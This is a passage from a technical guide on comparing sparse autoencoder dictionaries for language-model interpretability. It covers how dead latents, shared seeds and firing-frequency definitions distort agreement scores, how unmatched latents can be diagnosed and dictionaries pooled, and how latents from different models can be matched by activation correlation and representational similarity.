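An average such as PW-MCC also suffers, because dead latents take part in it at whatever similarity they happen to have. Suppose 70% of latents are live on both nodes and matched live latents have a mean cosine of 0.80. If the nodes used separate seeds, their dead latents point in unrelated directions and match only at chance level, about 0.16 for 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions. The score is

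0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.16 = 0.61

Now suppose the nodes started from one seed and the same latents died on both. Without a gradient, the dead vectors stay where the seed put them, so the two nodes hold identical copies, which match with a cosine of 1:

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.86

The live latents agree equally well in both cases. These figures are derived, not measured, and assume that the dead latents were dead from the start and that neither an auxiliary loss nor weight decay changed them. They also assume that a common seed doesn't make the live latents more alike, although it probably would. The table varies the assumptions and adds the strict shared fraction, supposing that half of the live latents are shared.

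| Case | Mean matched cosine | Strict shared fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate seeds | 0.61 | 35% |
| One seed, same latents dead on both nodes | 0.86 | 65% |
| One seed, a different random 30% dead on each node | 0.68 | 44% |
| Separate seeds, dead vectors shrunk to zero length | 0.56 | 35% |

In the third case, 9% of latents happen to be dead on both nodes and match perfectly. The fourth case can arise when a weight penalty shrinks the vectors of dead latents to zero, since standard code returns a cosine of 0 for a zero vector. The strict rule does not help when the nodes share a seed, because the encoder vectors of the dead latents are identical too.

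How closely real nodes resemble the second case depends on why their latents die. If the cause is a large average activation, as in the experiments of Simon and colleagues, two nodes that train autoencoders on the same layer with the same seed should begin with nearly the same dead latents, because they share the starting encoder vectors. AuxK rarely moves the dead latents whose values never rise above zero, so their vectors are the most likely to stay identical across the two nodes.

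If nodes publish only a raw average and their live shares, a reader can estimate the agreement between live latents, provided the seeds were separate:

live average ≈ (raw average − dead share × chance level) / live share

For the first case, this gives (0.61 − 0.30 × 0.16) / 0.70 = 0.80. When the nodes have different live shares, the formula should use the smaller share, because it limits the number of live pairs.

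In the handwritten-digit experiments in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, agreement scores are distorted in both directions. With encoders and decoders matched at the start and a penalty on squared weights, 12.5% of all latents met the strict rule, compared with 22.5% of live ones. The mean best cosine was misleading in the same setting, because adding the penalty lowered it from 0.48 to 0.39 while the strict shared fraction rose from 1.7% to 12.5%.

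With unrelated starting weights and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, the shared fraction was 3.2% over all latents and 0.6% over live ones, so some latents that the paper classes as dead must have matched across runs. Identical starting vectors can't explain these matches because the runs had different seeds. The penalty may have driven unused latents toward the same few weights, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

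### Published SAEs that share a seed

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between Gemma Scope SAEs trained on adjacent layers of Gemma 2. These SAEs all started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the paper's positive results probably depend on that.

Dead latents could be part of the reason. If two SAEs of the same size start from identical weights, a latent that is dead in both will look like a feature that persists from one layer to the next. Live latents that start from the same vector may also end up close together. Paulo and Belrose didn't separate the two effects.

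Nodes can often detect a shared initialization by comparing the index numbers of matched latents. When the order is arbitrary, each of n latents has a 1 in n chance of being paired with the latent of the same number, so about one such pair is expected whatever the dictionary size. All five example pairs that Paulo and Belrose list from separately seeded SAEs have different numbers, such as 12314 and 6024. If hundreds of pairs have the same number, the nodes almost certainly shared an initialization. The test doesn't work for ordered SAEs, which fix the order of latents on purpose.

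### Near-dead latents that converge

Separate seeds don't prevent every kind of false agreement. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda repeated the Bricken experiment on a different one-layer model, using an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty. None of the latents were completely dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder vectors of these rare latents formed a tight cluster, with 97.5% having a cosine above 0.95 with the cluster's average. A second SAE with a different seed had a similar cluster, and the averages of the two clusters had a cosine of 0.96.

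Suppose each rare latent has a cosine of 0.95 with its own cluster's average and deviates from it in an unrelated direction. Two rare latents from different SAEs would then have an encoder cosine of about 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.87, where 0.96 is the cosine between the two cluster averages. A score based only on encoder vectors would count nearly 10,000 pairs as close matches.

Decoder scores and the strict rule should be mostly unaffected by the problem, because the rare latents' decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. Activation correlations might be affected, since 95% of the rare latents fired together on one input.

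Removing the cluster barely affected the SAE, lowering the share of the model's predictive ability that the reconstruction preserved from 92% to 91%. A commenter on the post suggested that these latents were still dying. They argued that training pushes a latent with no useful role to fire as rarely as possible, so if one encoder direction achieves that, all such latents will drift toward it. Nanda found the argument persuasive. It also fits what happened when he tried to fix the problem by keeping the weights at right angles to the shared direction, which only produced a new cluster along another one.

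### What counts as dead

Counting latents that never fire would not have revealed any problem with Nanda's SAE. Researchers use several other definitions of a dead latent, which can classify the same latent differently. The table applies five of them to a latent that fires at random on one token in 500,000.

| A latent is not live if | Used by | Result for the example latent |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't fire in 10 million tokens | Gao and colleagues | Live, with about 20 firings expected |
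| It doesn't fire in 1 million samples | *SynthSAEBench* | Dead 14% of the time |
| It doesn't fire for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens | Gerasimov and colleagues | Dead 72% of the time |
| It fires fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens | Lim and colleagues | Not live, with 2 or 3 firings expected |
| Its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.1 or less | *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* | Depends on its weights |

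The percentages come from e^(−W/500,000), where W is the window in tokens. Real latents often fire several times in one document and then not for a long time, so they will look dead more often than the formula gives.

The definitions serve different purposes. Gerasimov and colleagues use their short window during training to decide which latents get the auxiliary loss, where wrongly labeling a live latent as dead does little harm. Lim and colleagues needed enough firings to calculate reliable statistics, and they didn't want their method for predicting stability to succeed just by recognizing dead latents.

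The definition based on weights needs no text. It would probably also catch many of Nanda's rare latents, because the commenter found that those latents' encoder and decoder vectors had dot products spread widely around zero. It works best when the cosines fall into two clear groups, as they did for TopK SAEs with the weight penalty but not for BatchTopK.

A minimum firing rate removes useful latents along with useless ones. By the end of training, most of Nanda's rare latents fired between 30 and 100 times per million tokens. In the TopK SAE that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, 2,669 latents (16% of the dictionary) fired fewer than about 54 times per million tokens, but their mean matched cosine across seeds was 0.73. A minimum high enough to remove Nanda's rare latents would remove these too.

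Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the text as much as on the window. A latent for Arabic script is live on a node whose text includes Arabic and dead on a node that counts firings over English only. If each node counts on its own text, node B may lack the latent, which is a real difference between the dictionaries, or it may have the latent but no text that activates it. These cases call for different responses, and running both SAEs on the same text, including some Arabic, distinguishes them.

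### How much of a drop dead latents explain

Lim and colleagues provide the clearest test of the correction. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels, training each on 1 billion tokens. They called a latent stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. The last column is the stable share divided by the live share, assuming every stable latent is live.

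| Active latents per token | Live | Stable, of all latents | Stable, of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | 66% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | 62% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 16% |

As the number of active latents per token rises from 64 to 256, the stable share of the whole dictionary falls by a factor of 19. The live share falls by a factor of 4.5, and the stable share of live latents falls by a factor of 4.2. Dead latents account for about half of the drop on a log scale, and the rest comes from lower agreement between latents that do fire. Only about 1,750 latents are live at the highest setting, so the average live latent fires on about one token in seven. Latents that fire this often are unlikely to represent specific concepts.

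The corrected figure depends on the definition of "live". Lim and colleagues also report that 69.3% of latents never fired at the highest setting. If all of the other 30.7% count as live, the stable share of live latents is 11% instead of 16%.

The correction can also reverse a ranking. With 64 active latents and 500 million tokens, 57.2% of latents were stable on GPT-2 and 56.2% on Pythia-410M. But 97.3% of latents were live in GPT-2's SAE and 91.9% in Pythia's, so the stable share of live latents is 59% on GPT-2 and 61% on Pythia-410M. Both gaps are too small to mean much, which is a good reason not to rank nodes on raw scores this close.

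### TopK against ReLU

Dead latents may also help explain why Song and colleagues ranked TopK first and ReLU with an L1 penalty last, while both Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found ReLU more reproducible. Song's PW-MCC was 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 for TopK and 0.57 for ReLU on Gemma-2-2B.

Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAE had more latents that rarely or never fired, and that the histogram of its matched similarities peaked at zero, which they attribute to dead latents. They don't give a dead count, but if the live ReLU latents agreed as well as the TopK latents did, between 42% and 52% of the Pythia dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average similarity down to 0.47. The lower figure applies if dead latents contribute nothing to the average, and the higher one if they match at chance level. For Gemma-2-2B, the range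 is 28% to 32%. Other groups have seen dead shares of this size in SAEs trained without a remedy for dead latents.

Correcting for dead latents would hardly change the TopK score. Song and colleagues list firing frequencies for 16,263 of their 16,384 TopK latents, and the missing 121 presumably never fired. The listed latents have a mean similarity of 0.83.

The GPT-2 results of Gerasimov and colleagues fit the same explanation. The most reproducible SAE in their comparison was a ReLU SAE with 62 active latents, in which only 0.3% of latents were unstable. A dead latent that still pointed in its random starting direction would almost never match a latent in SAEs trained with other seeds, so it would count as unstable. This SAE therefore had very few such latents.

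Song and colleagues may have lost ReLU latents by raising the sparsity penalty too quickly. *SynthSAEBench* reports no problem with dead latents in L1 SAEs when the penalty rises gradually over the first third of training. Song and colleagues raised theirs over 5,000 of about 244,000 steps, or 2% of training. *SynthSAEBench* uses artificial data, so this is only a possible cause.

Several other differences between the studies could matter:

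- **Metric.** The choice of score can't account for the whole conflict. In the ReLU SAE of Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of latents had a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. The mean best cosine must therefore be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.54, which is already above Song's 0.47 on Pythia. The SAEs themselves must differ.
- **Tuning.** Song and colleagues chose the settings with the highest PW-MCC for each type of SAE. On Pythia, the best TopK setting was 20 active latents, the lowest they tried, and the best ReLU penalty was the highest they tried. Either type might have scored better beyond the range. The TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues had between 32 and 80 active latents, which lowers agreement.
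- **Explained variance.** ReLU reconstructs less well at the same sparsity, so its agreement could come from learning an easier dictionary. But ReLU still leads in the GPT-2 results when explained variance is nearly equal, at about 86%, with 76% of its latents stable compared with 62% for TopK.

Dead latents probably explain a good part of Song's low ReLU scores, and recomputing those scores on live latents alone would show how much. The same caution applies to JumpReLU, which looked like a reasonable default in the GPT-2 results. Song and colleagues measured a PW-MCC of 0.74 for it on Gemma-2-2B but only 0.49 on Pythia-160M, where it also had several dead latents. A node that chooses JumpReLU should check how many of its latents are live before relying on the GPT-2 results.

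### A reporting procedure

Nodes can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on how to count before they compare.

1. **Choose a common reference text.** Ten million held-out tokens, drawn from the kinds of text that both nodes used, is a reasonable size. Each node also reports how many of its latents fire on its own training text but not on the reference text. If that number is large, the reference text is too narrow.
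2. **Use one window and one rule.** A latent is live if it fires at least once on the reference text. Nodes should apply the activation rule that the SAE uses after training, which for BatchTopK means the fixed threshold.
3. **Check that the seeds were separate.** Count the matched pairs whose latents have the same index number. More than a handful suggests a common start.
4. **Remove dead latents before matching.** If they stay in, the Hungarian algorithm may break up a good live pair to gain a little similarity elsewhere.
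5. **Publish the number of shared latents with three denominators.** If the nodes in the opening example share 8,000 latents, that is 49% of the dictionary, 51% of A's live latents and 70% of B's. The last figure alone would hide the fact that A has 4,096 more live latents than B. A live-only score can also rise because latents died, as it did with the weight penalty on Pythia-70M.
6. **Break the score down by firing frequency.** For the rarest latents, also report the mean cosine between each encoder vector and the group's average. A value near 1 points to a cluster like Nanda's, and the nodes should then leave those latents out of any score that uses encoder vectors or activations.

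## Finding out why live latents go unmatched

Two dictionaries can still disagree after dead latents are removed. In the best setting Lim and colleagues tried, about a third of live latents did not reappear in both of the other runs. An unmatched live latent could be noise from one training run, detect a concept that the other SAE has no latent for, or cover part of a region of activation space that the other SAE divides differently. Nodes can ignore noise, but a missing concept leaves one node's account of the model incomplete, and a region divided in two ways means that the nodes agree more than their matched latents suggest.

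### What unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

To find out how much each group matters, they set some latents of a trained SAE to zero, decoded the rest and measured the loss in explained variance. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they reach high values less often. Masking equal numbers would therefore remove less activation from the unstable group, so they masked four unstable latents for every stable one. Explained variance barely changed when they masked unstable latents, but it fell much further when they masked a quarter as many stable ones. They found the same pattern when they put the masked reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted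 the next token.

Unstable latents therefore carry little of the average signal. They could still matter for an audit, because a latent that fires only on rare but critical tokens would hardly affect an average over ordinary text.

Unstable and stable latents also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mostly concern spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while those of stable latents more often concern how words work together, such as phrases of purpose like "so as to". The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. After seeing 50 labelled descriptions from each group, GPT-5 sorted 100 new ones into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

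### One region, two sets of directions

The latents of two nodes can span the same region of activation space without any of them matching. Suppose a layer uses a three-dimensional region, and node A's latents point along its axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Node B's latents point along (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to one another. Every cosine between a latent of A and a latent of B is 0.67 or −0.33, so no pair reaches the threshold of 0.7. Both nodes still reconstruct the activation (1, 2, 3) exactly, A with the values 1, 2 and 3 and B with the values 2, 1 and 3.

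Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern among GPT-2's unstable latents. They first computed the effective rank of the decoder vectors in equal-sized samples of stable and unstable latents. It was about 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions (roughly 500) for unstable latents and 81% (roughly 620) for stable ones.

Then they took the main directions of one SAE's unstable decoder vectors and measured how much of another SAE's unstable vectors lay in the space those directions span. The directions captured nearly as much of the second SAE's unstable vectors as of the first's. A classifier trained to pick out unstable decoder vectors in one SAE also worked about equally well on another. Its F1 score, which balances missed latents against false alarms, was about 0.7 on both, while labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2 or less.

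This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would capture about 65% of the squared length of any set of vectors. Nodes that compare subspaces should therefore report the number of directions r and the chance level r/d beside the score. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results don't prove that every unstable latent comes from a shared region.

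Some concepts may have no preferred set of directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model's activations for the days of the week lie along a closed curve. An SAE can represent such a curve with a few latents that span the space around it, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. The paper finds that real SAEs mix the two, so different runs can divide the same curve differently and still reconstruct it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that giving each latent a single decoder direction causes features with two or more dimensions to split across several latents.

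Decoder cosines alone may not reveal such a group. Latents that cover different stretches of a curve seldom fire together, so Bhalla and colleagues search for latents whose firing is strongly linked, whether they tend to fire together or separately. A node can run that search on its own SAE and then compare whole groups with another node's.

### A synthetic test with known features

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared region is enough to cause instability. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions, each the sum of 8 features from a known set of 100. Of the 100 features, 80 pointed in general directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The researchers then trained TopK SAEs on these activations with several random seeds.

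The latents for the 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The latents for the plane features still spanned subspaces that were clearly more similar across seeds than chance would produce, so the SAEs had found the region but did not consistently learn the same features within it.

Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain the unmatched latents. A cosine of at least 0.7 covers about 91 of the 360 degrees around a latent, so a single latent pointing in a random direction in the plane would match it 25% of the time. Four random latents would produce a match 69% of the time, and twenty would almost always produce one. If the SAEs used many latents for the plane, those latents must also have had components outside it.

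The data did contain enough information to find the hidden features. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of all the other latents and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were noticeably closer to the true features than the SAE's own latents. However, the number of hidden features must be known in advance, and retraining the encoder around the new vectors did not improve explained variance.

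### When two SAEs should learn the same dictionary

Song and colleagues use older mathematics to ask when a dictionary is unique. They start from the spark condition, which holds if no activation can be written in two different ways using at most k latents each. The toy SAE fails this condition for k = 2 because its activation (2, 4) equals both 2 × across + 4 × up and 3.33 × slant + 1.33 × up.

Suppose two sets of latent values, each with at most k active latents, decode to the same activation. Their difference uses at most 2k latents and decodes to zero. If every set of 2k decoder vectors is linearly independent, the difference must be zero, so the two sets of values are identical. With 64 active latents, 2k is 128, and 128 vectors can easily be independent in 768 dimensions. The synthetic plane doesn't meet this condition, because every set of 16 decoder vectors would have to be independent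 and any three vectors in a plane are dependent.

By the theorem that Song and colleagues adapt, there is a set of activations such that, if two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both rebuild the whole set exactly with at most k latents per activation, they must be the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. They argue that TopK training pushes toward these requirements, because TopK allows only k active latents and the loss pushes the reconstruction error toward zero. Encoding a decoded set of latent values should also return the same values, and they prove that this property implies the spark condition.

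Real SAEs don't meet the requirements:

- **Exact reconstruction.** The GPT-2 SAEs with 64 active latents leave about 11% of the variance unexplained.
- **Enough data.** The theorem's set has k × C(n, k)² activations, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. For 16,384 latents with 20 active, that is about 10¹³³.
- **A fixed number of separate features.** Tokens may need different numbers of latents, and a curve like the days of the week doesn't reduce to a fixed list of directions.

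The conference version of Song and colleagues' paper describes the theory as applying to an "idealized setting". The theorem explains why SAEs can agree but doesn't predict how much real SAEs will agree.

Two encoders can also share one dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per token, on Pythia-160M. Matched decoder vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, but the two sets of active latents on a given token had an intersection over union of only 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 shared latents out of 40.

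Their theory replaces the spark condition with a stricter one that also allows for small errors. The latents active on any two inputs must be nearly at right angles to each other, so that a small change in the activation can't require a large change in the latent values. If reconstruction error is also low and the latents appear in enough different combinations, two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and latent values.

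Allowing latents to take negative values raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.63 on Pythia-160M but made reconstruction slightly worse. A more powerful encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but reduced the overlap to 0.38. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training with this encoder gets stuck in different solutions.

### Too many latents or too few

Song and colleagues compare three regimes, including the artificial-data test with 160 latents for 80 known features. The table gives the mean matched cosine in each.

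| Regime | Latents | True features | Similarity to true features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About 0.97 |
| Redundant | 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Compressive | 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the redundant regime, an unmatched latent is often a spare copy of a feature that both SAEs have learned. In the compressive regime, neither SAE has enough latents for all the features, so an unmatched latent may represent a real feature that the other SAE left out.

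A real SAE can be in several regimes at once, because some concepts are much more common than others. Song and colleagues simulated this with clusters of features that appeared at different rates. The number of latents an SAE gave a cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4, so a cluster twice as common got about 2.6 times as many latents. With 10 clusters of 80 features and only 80 latents, their formula predicts that the most common cluster gets about 38 latents and the rarest gets one or two. The same dictionary may therefore have spare latents for common concepts and almost none for rare ones.

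The results on Pythia-160M fit this account. The table shows how closely matched latents agreed between runs of the TopK SAE.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean matched cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Individual latents varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.30 among those that fired between 2.4 and 54 times per million tokens. Many rare latents therefore matched almost perfectly while others hardly matched at all.

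Lim and colleagues measured how well frequency separates stable from unstable latents using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Frequency alone scored 0.61 on Pythia-70M and 0.49 on GPT-2, so nodes shouldn't use it to decide which latents to trust.

### Useful decomposition or common standard

Researchers disagree about what the unmatched latents imply. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. They see finding features as dividing the space into useful categories, which people can divide further.

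Paulo and Belrose's main evidence is that many unmatched latents make sense. They scored each latent's automatically generated description by how well it predicted where the latent fired. Latents that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored well. One such latent fired on articles and other common words in legal text, and its description scored 0.91. The description of its nearest counterpart in another SAE, which mentioned punctuation and short connecting words, scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose picked their examples to show this contrast. If each run finds some sensible categories that the others miss, no single run finds them all.

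Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful when it is stable, and that the right training choices can make it so, citing their TopK score of 0.80. They also had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. They think exploratory work can use a single run, but claims about causes or safety need evidence that the latents recur across runs.

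The disagreement is about whether better training would eliminate the remaining mismatch. So far it hasn't. Many latents in Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs had no match in the others, and on GPT-2, longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8% but no further. But the same GPT-2 experiments found thousands of latents that recurred in nearly every run, which would be unlikely if the choice of categories were mostly arbitrary. Nodes can reasonably require individual latents to meet Song and colleagues' standard and treat the rest of the dictionary as one useful description among several.

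### Predicting stability from one run

Estimating reappearance probability takes many SAEs. Lim and colleagues tried to predict it from a single SAE using neighbour crowding, which is a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. On Pythia-70M, this measure had an AUROC of 0.82. Adding five other statistics, such as how often the latent fires and how much reconstruction worsens without it, raised the AUROC to 0.87.

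Latents in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction but would have more freedom in a crowded region. One possible explanation is that models represent important concepts with dense groups of directions, so every SAE places latents there.

Another possible explanation is that every latent in a crowded region has a close match by accident. Two tests count against this. After the other dictionary was randomly rotated, crowding predicted which latents had the closest matches no better than chance. The activations of matched latents also agreed most in the most crowded regions.

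These findings are compatible with the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found. Lim and colleagues tested matched latents, while the subspace result concerns unmatched ones. Unstable latents can also be isolated from one another within a 500-dimensional subspace, which has room for thousands of nearly perpendicular directions.

A node could train the predictor once on a small model and apply it elsewhere, within limits:

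- On Pythia-410M, a predictor trained on Pythia-70M scored 0.82, compared with 0.83 for one trained on the larger model's own labels.
- On GPT-2, it scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing, because one statistic varied 142 times as much as in Pythia-70M. Rescaling each statistic to GPT-2's own range raised the score to 0.77.
- When Lim and colleagues trained it on SAEs with 50 million training tokens and applied it at 1 billion, it scored 0.70.
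- They tested only TopK SAEs at one layer per model, with a shared data order.

The predictor can help decide which of a node's latents to study first. A high score isn't evidence that another node's autoencoder has learned the same latent, so the predictor can't replace the comparison.

### A control with random models

Good descriptions of unmatched latents are weak evidence that the latents reflect something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on the activations of these randomized models. In many settings, descriptions of the resulting latents scored about as well as descriptions of latents from trained models, though the gap was larger for small models.

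The latents from the random models mostly fired on one or a few specific tokens. This makes sense because a network with random weights still carries information about which token it received, and an SAE can pick that up. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the description scores fell to about chance.

Agreement between seeds did distinguish the two cases. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings as before. The stable fraction collapsed at a wide range of cosine thresholds, even though automatic descriptions could still score highly. This comparison covers only one architecture, but it is a good reason to check that a latent recurs across seeds before relying on its description.

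Reconstruction isn't a safe check either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports only modest losses on reconstruction-based measures when an SAE's encoder or decoder vectors stay frozen at random values.

### Sorting unmatched latents

Nodes that have each trained two SAEs can work through the steps below in order. Steps 2 and 5 are suggestions based on the evidence above, and nodes should first try step 2 on artificial data where they know which features are missing.

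1. **Look for the latent in the node's own second run.** If it recurs there but not in the other node's SAEs, the cause is probably a difference in data or settings. If it doesn't recur there either, the seed is a likely cause.
2. **Check whether the other SAE covers its direction.** On tokens where A's latent fires, compute

   missed share = Σ (a · (x − x̂))² / Σ (a · (x − μ))²

   where a is the latent's decoder vector, x̂ is B's reconstruction and μ is the average activation. A value near 0 means that B describes the direction with other latents, as in the three-dimensional example. A value near 1 suggests a missing concept. Matched latents provide a baseline.
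3. **Compare the remaining latents as a group.** Take the r main directions of A's unmatched decoder vectors and measure how much of B's unmatched vectors they capture. Set the result beside the chance level r/d and the figure for A's own two runs.
4. **Repeat the comparison on a copy of the model with random weights.** Agreement that survives there doesn't come from anything the model learned.
5. **Match each claim to the evidence for it.** Nodes can make claims about individual latents when those latents are stable, and about a region when only the subspace recurs. They should label anything else as an observation from one run.

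A shared subspace alone isn't evidence that latents are interchangeable, since even latents with a one-to-one match often fail the ablation test of Li.

### Pooling several SAEs

Nodes that exchange dictionaries can also build a better one together. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors from several SAEs, leaving out any vector whose cosine similarity to one already in the pool was 0.7 or more. They kept the 16,384 vectors with the highest reappearance probability and trained the resulting SAE on about 2 million more tokens.

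The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its latents had better automatic descriptions (0.85 vs. 0.82) and did slightly better in a test of how well single latents detect known concepts (0.67 vs. 0.66). It did slightly worse in two tests that remove a concept by switching latents off. A pool of four SAEs was enough to select mostly reproducible latents, so a small group of nodes could try this.

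The extra training made some of the chosen latents less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction. Nodes should therefore score the pooled dictionary again after training, preferably against SAEs that did not contribute to it.

A simpler method is to keep every latent. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) averaged the reconstructions of eight SAEs with different seeds, which is equivalent to joining their dictionaries, and compared the result with one large SAE with the same total number of latents. On Pythia-160M, agreement between independent repeats, measured by mean best cosine, was 0.73 for the joined dictionaries and 0.20 for the large SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.63 and 0.27. The large SAE is a weak baseline, though, because its score on Pythia is barely above the chance level for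 768 dimensions.

Joined dictionaries also contain many near-duplicates. When Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information by switching off the 20 most relevant latents, the joined SAEs did worse than the single large one, probably because other copies remained active. Removing duplicates, as Gerasimov and colleagues do, should reduce this problem. Their procedure keeps the first copy it finds, so the order in which nodes' latents enter the pool determines which copy is kept. Nodes should randomize that order and record which node supplied each latent.

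## Comparing nodes that run different models

Pooling dictionaries works only when every SAE was trained on the same model. Nodes that train their own language models, or pick different open ones, can't match decoder vectors. They can instead compare when latents fire, compare how the latents within each dictionary relate to one another, or train a joint SAE on both models.

### Why decoder cosines stop working

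Suppose node B copies node A's model, rotates every activation at one layer by 90 degrees, and builds the reverse rotation into the next layer. The two models give the same output on every input. But a latent with the decoder vector (1, 0) in A has the vector (0, 1) in B, so the cosine between them is 0. Separately trained models start from different random weights, so they can differ by an unknown rotation even when they represent the same features.

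Different models also often have activations of different widths. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers per activation at each layer and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors is undefined. Models fine-tuned from the same base model are an exception, because they start from the same weights and mostly keep the same axes.

### Matching latents by when they fire

Latents from different models can be compared by their activations on the same text. Nodes that share a model can use activation correlation to check pairs already matched by cosine similarity. When the models differ, correlation has to find the pairs, so each latent in A is matched to the latent in B whose activations on the same tokens correlate best with its own. Bricken and colleagues found the second model's Arabic-script latent this way.

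In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) applied the method to whole dictionaries. They compared Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, an architecture with no attention layers. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer of each model, ran a million tokens of web text through both models, and found the best-matching Mamba latent for each Pythia latent. They then repeated the search with easier comparisons.

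| Pythia latents compared with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Latents of a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Latents of SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Latents of SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity across the two architectures. For latents, changing only the SAEs accounted for most of the drop from a perfect score. Changing the model's seed lowered the score by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by 0.02 more. Matching latents also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a latent from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one near layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

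Wang and colleagues found that more than 30% of Pythia's latents had a partner with a correlation above 0.95, but these were mostly simple latents that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Latents for more complex themes typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because the two latents in a pair responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. The latents with the lowest correlations mostly had no clear meaning.

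Rare latents can also match by chance. If a latent fires on only one token in the sample, it has a correlation of exactly 1 with any latent in the other model that fires only on that token. The risk grows as the sample shrinks, so nodes should set a minimum number of firings and repeat the search after shuffling one model's tokens.

Correlation also requires both models to split text into tokens at the same places, but a word that is one token for one model may be three for another. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a method called semantic window expansion to align activations from models with different tokenizers. A simpler option is to compare activations only at positions where both tokenizers end a word, though this discards some data.

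### Comparing the shape of two dictionaries

Rotating a set of vectors changes their directions but not the distances between them. If the two models organise these concepts alike, and "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close together in A's dictionary and far from "piano", the same should hold in B's.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) turns this into a score by listing the distance between every pair of latents in each dictionary and computing the rank correlation of the two lists. Suppose the distances for Monday–Tuesday, Monday–piano and Tuesday–piano are 0.5, 1.3 and 1.4 in A, and 0.6, 1.1 and 1.2 in B. The ranks agree, so the score is 1. The latents have to be paired correctly first. If the nodes had wrongly paired A's Monday with B's piano and A's piano with B's Monday, B's list would be 1.2, 1.1 and 0.6, and the score would be −1.

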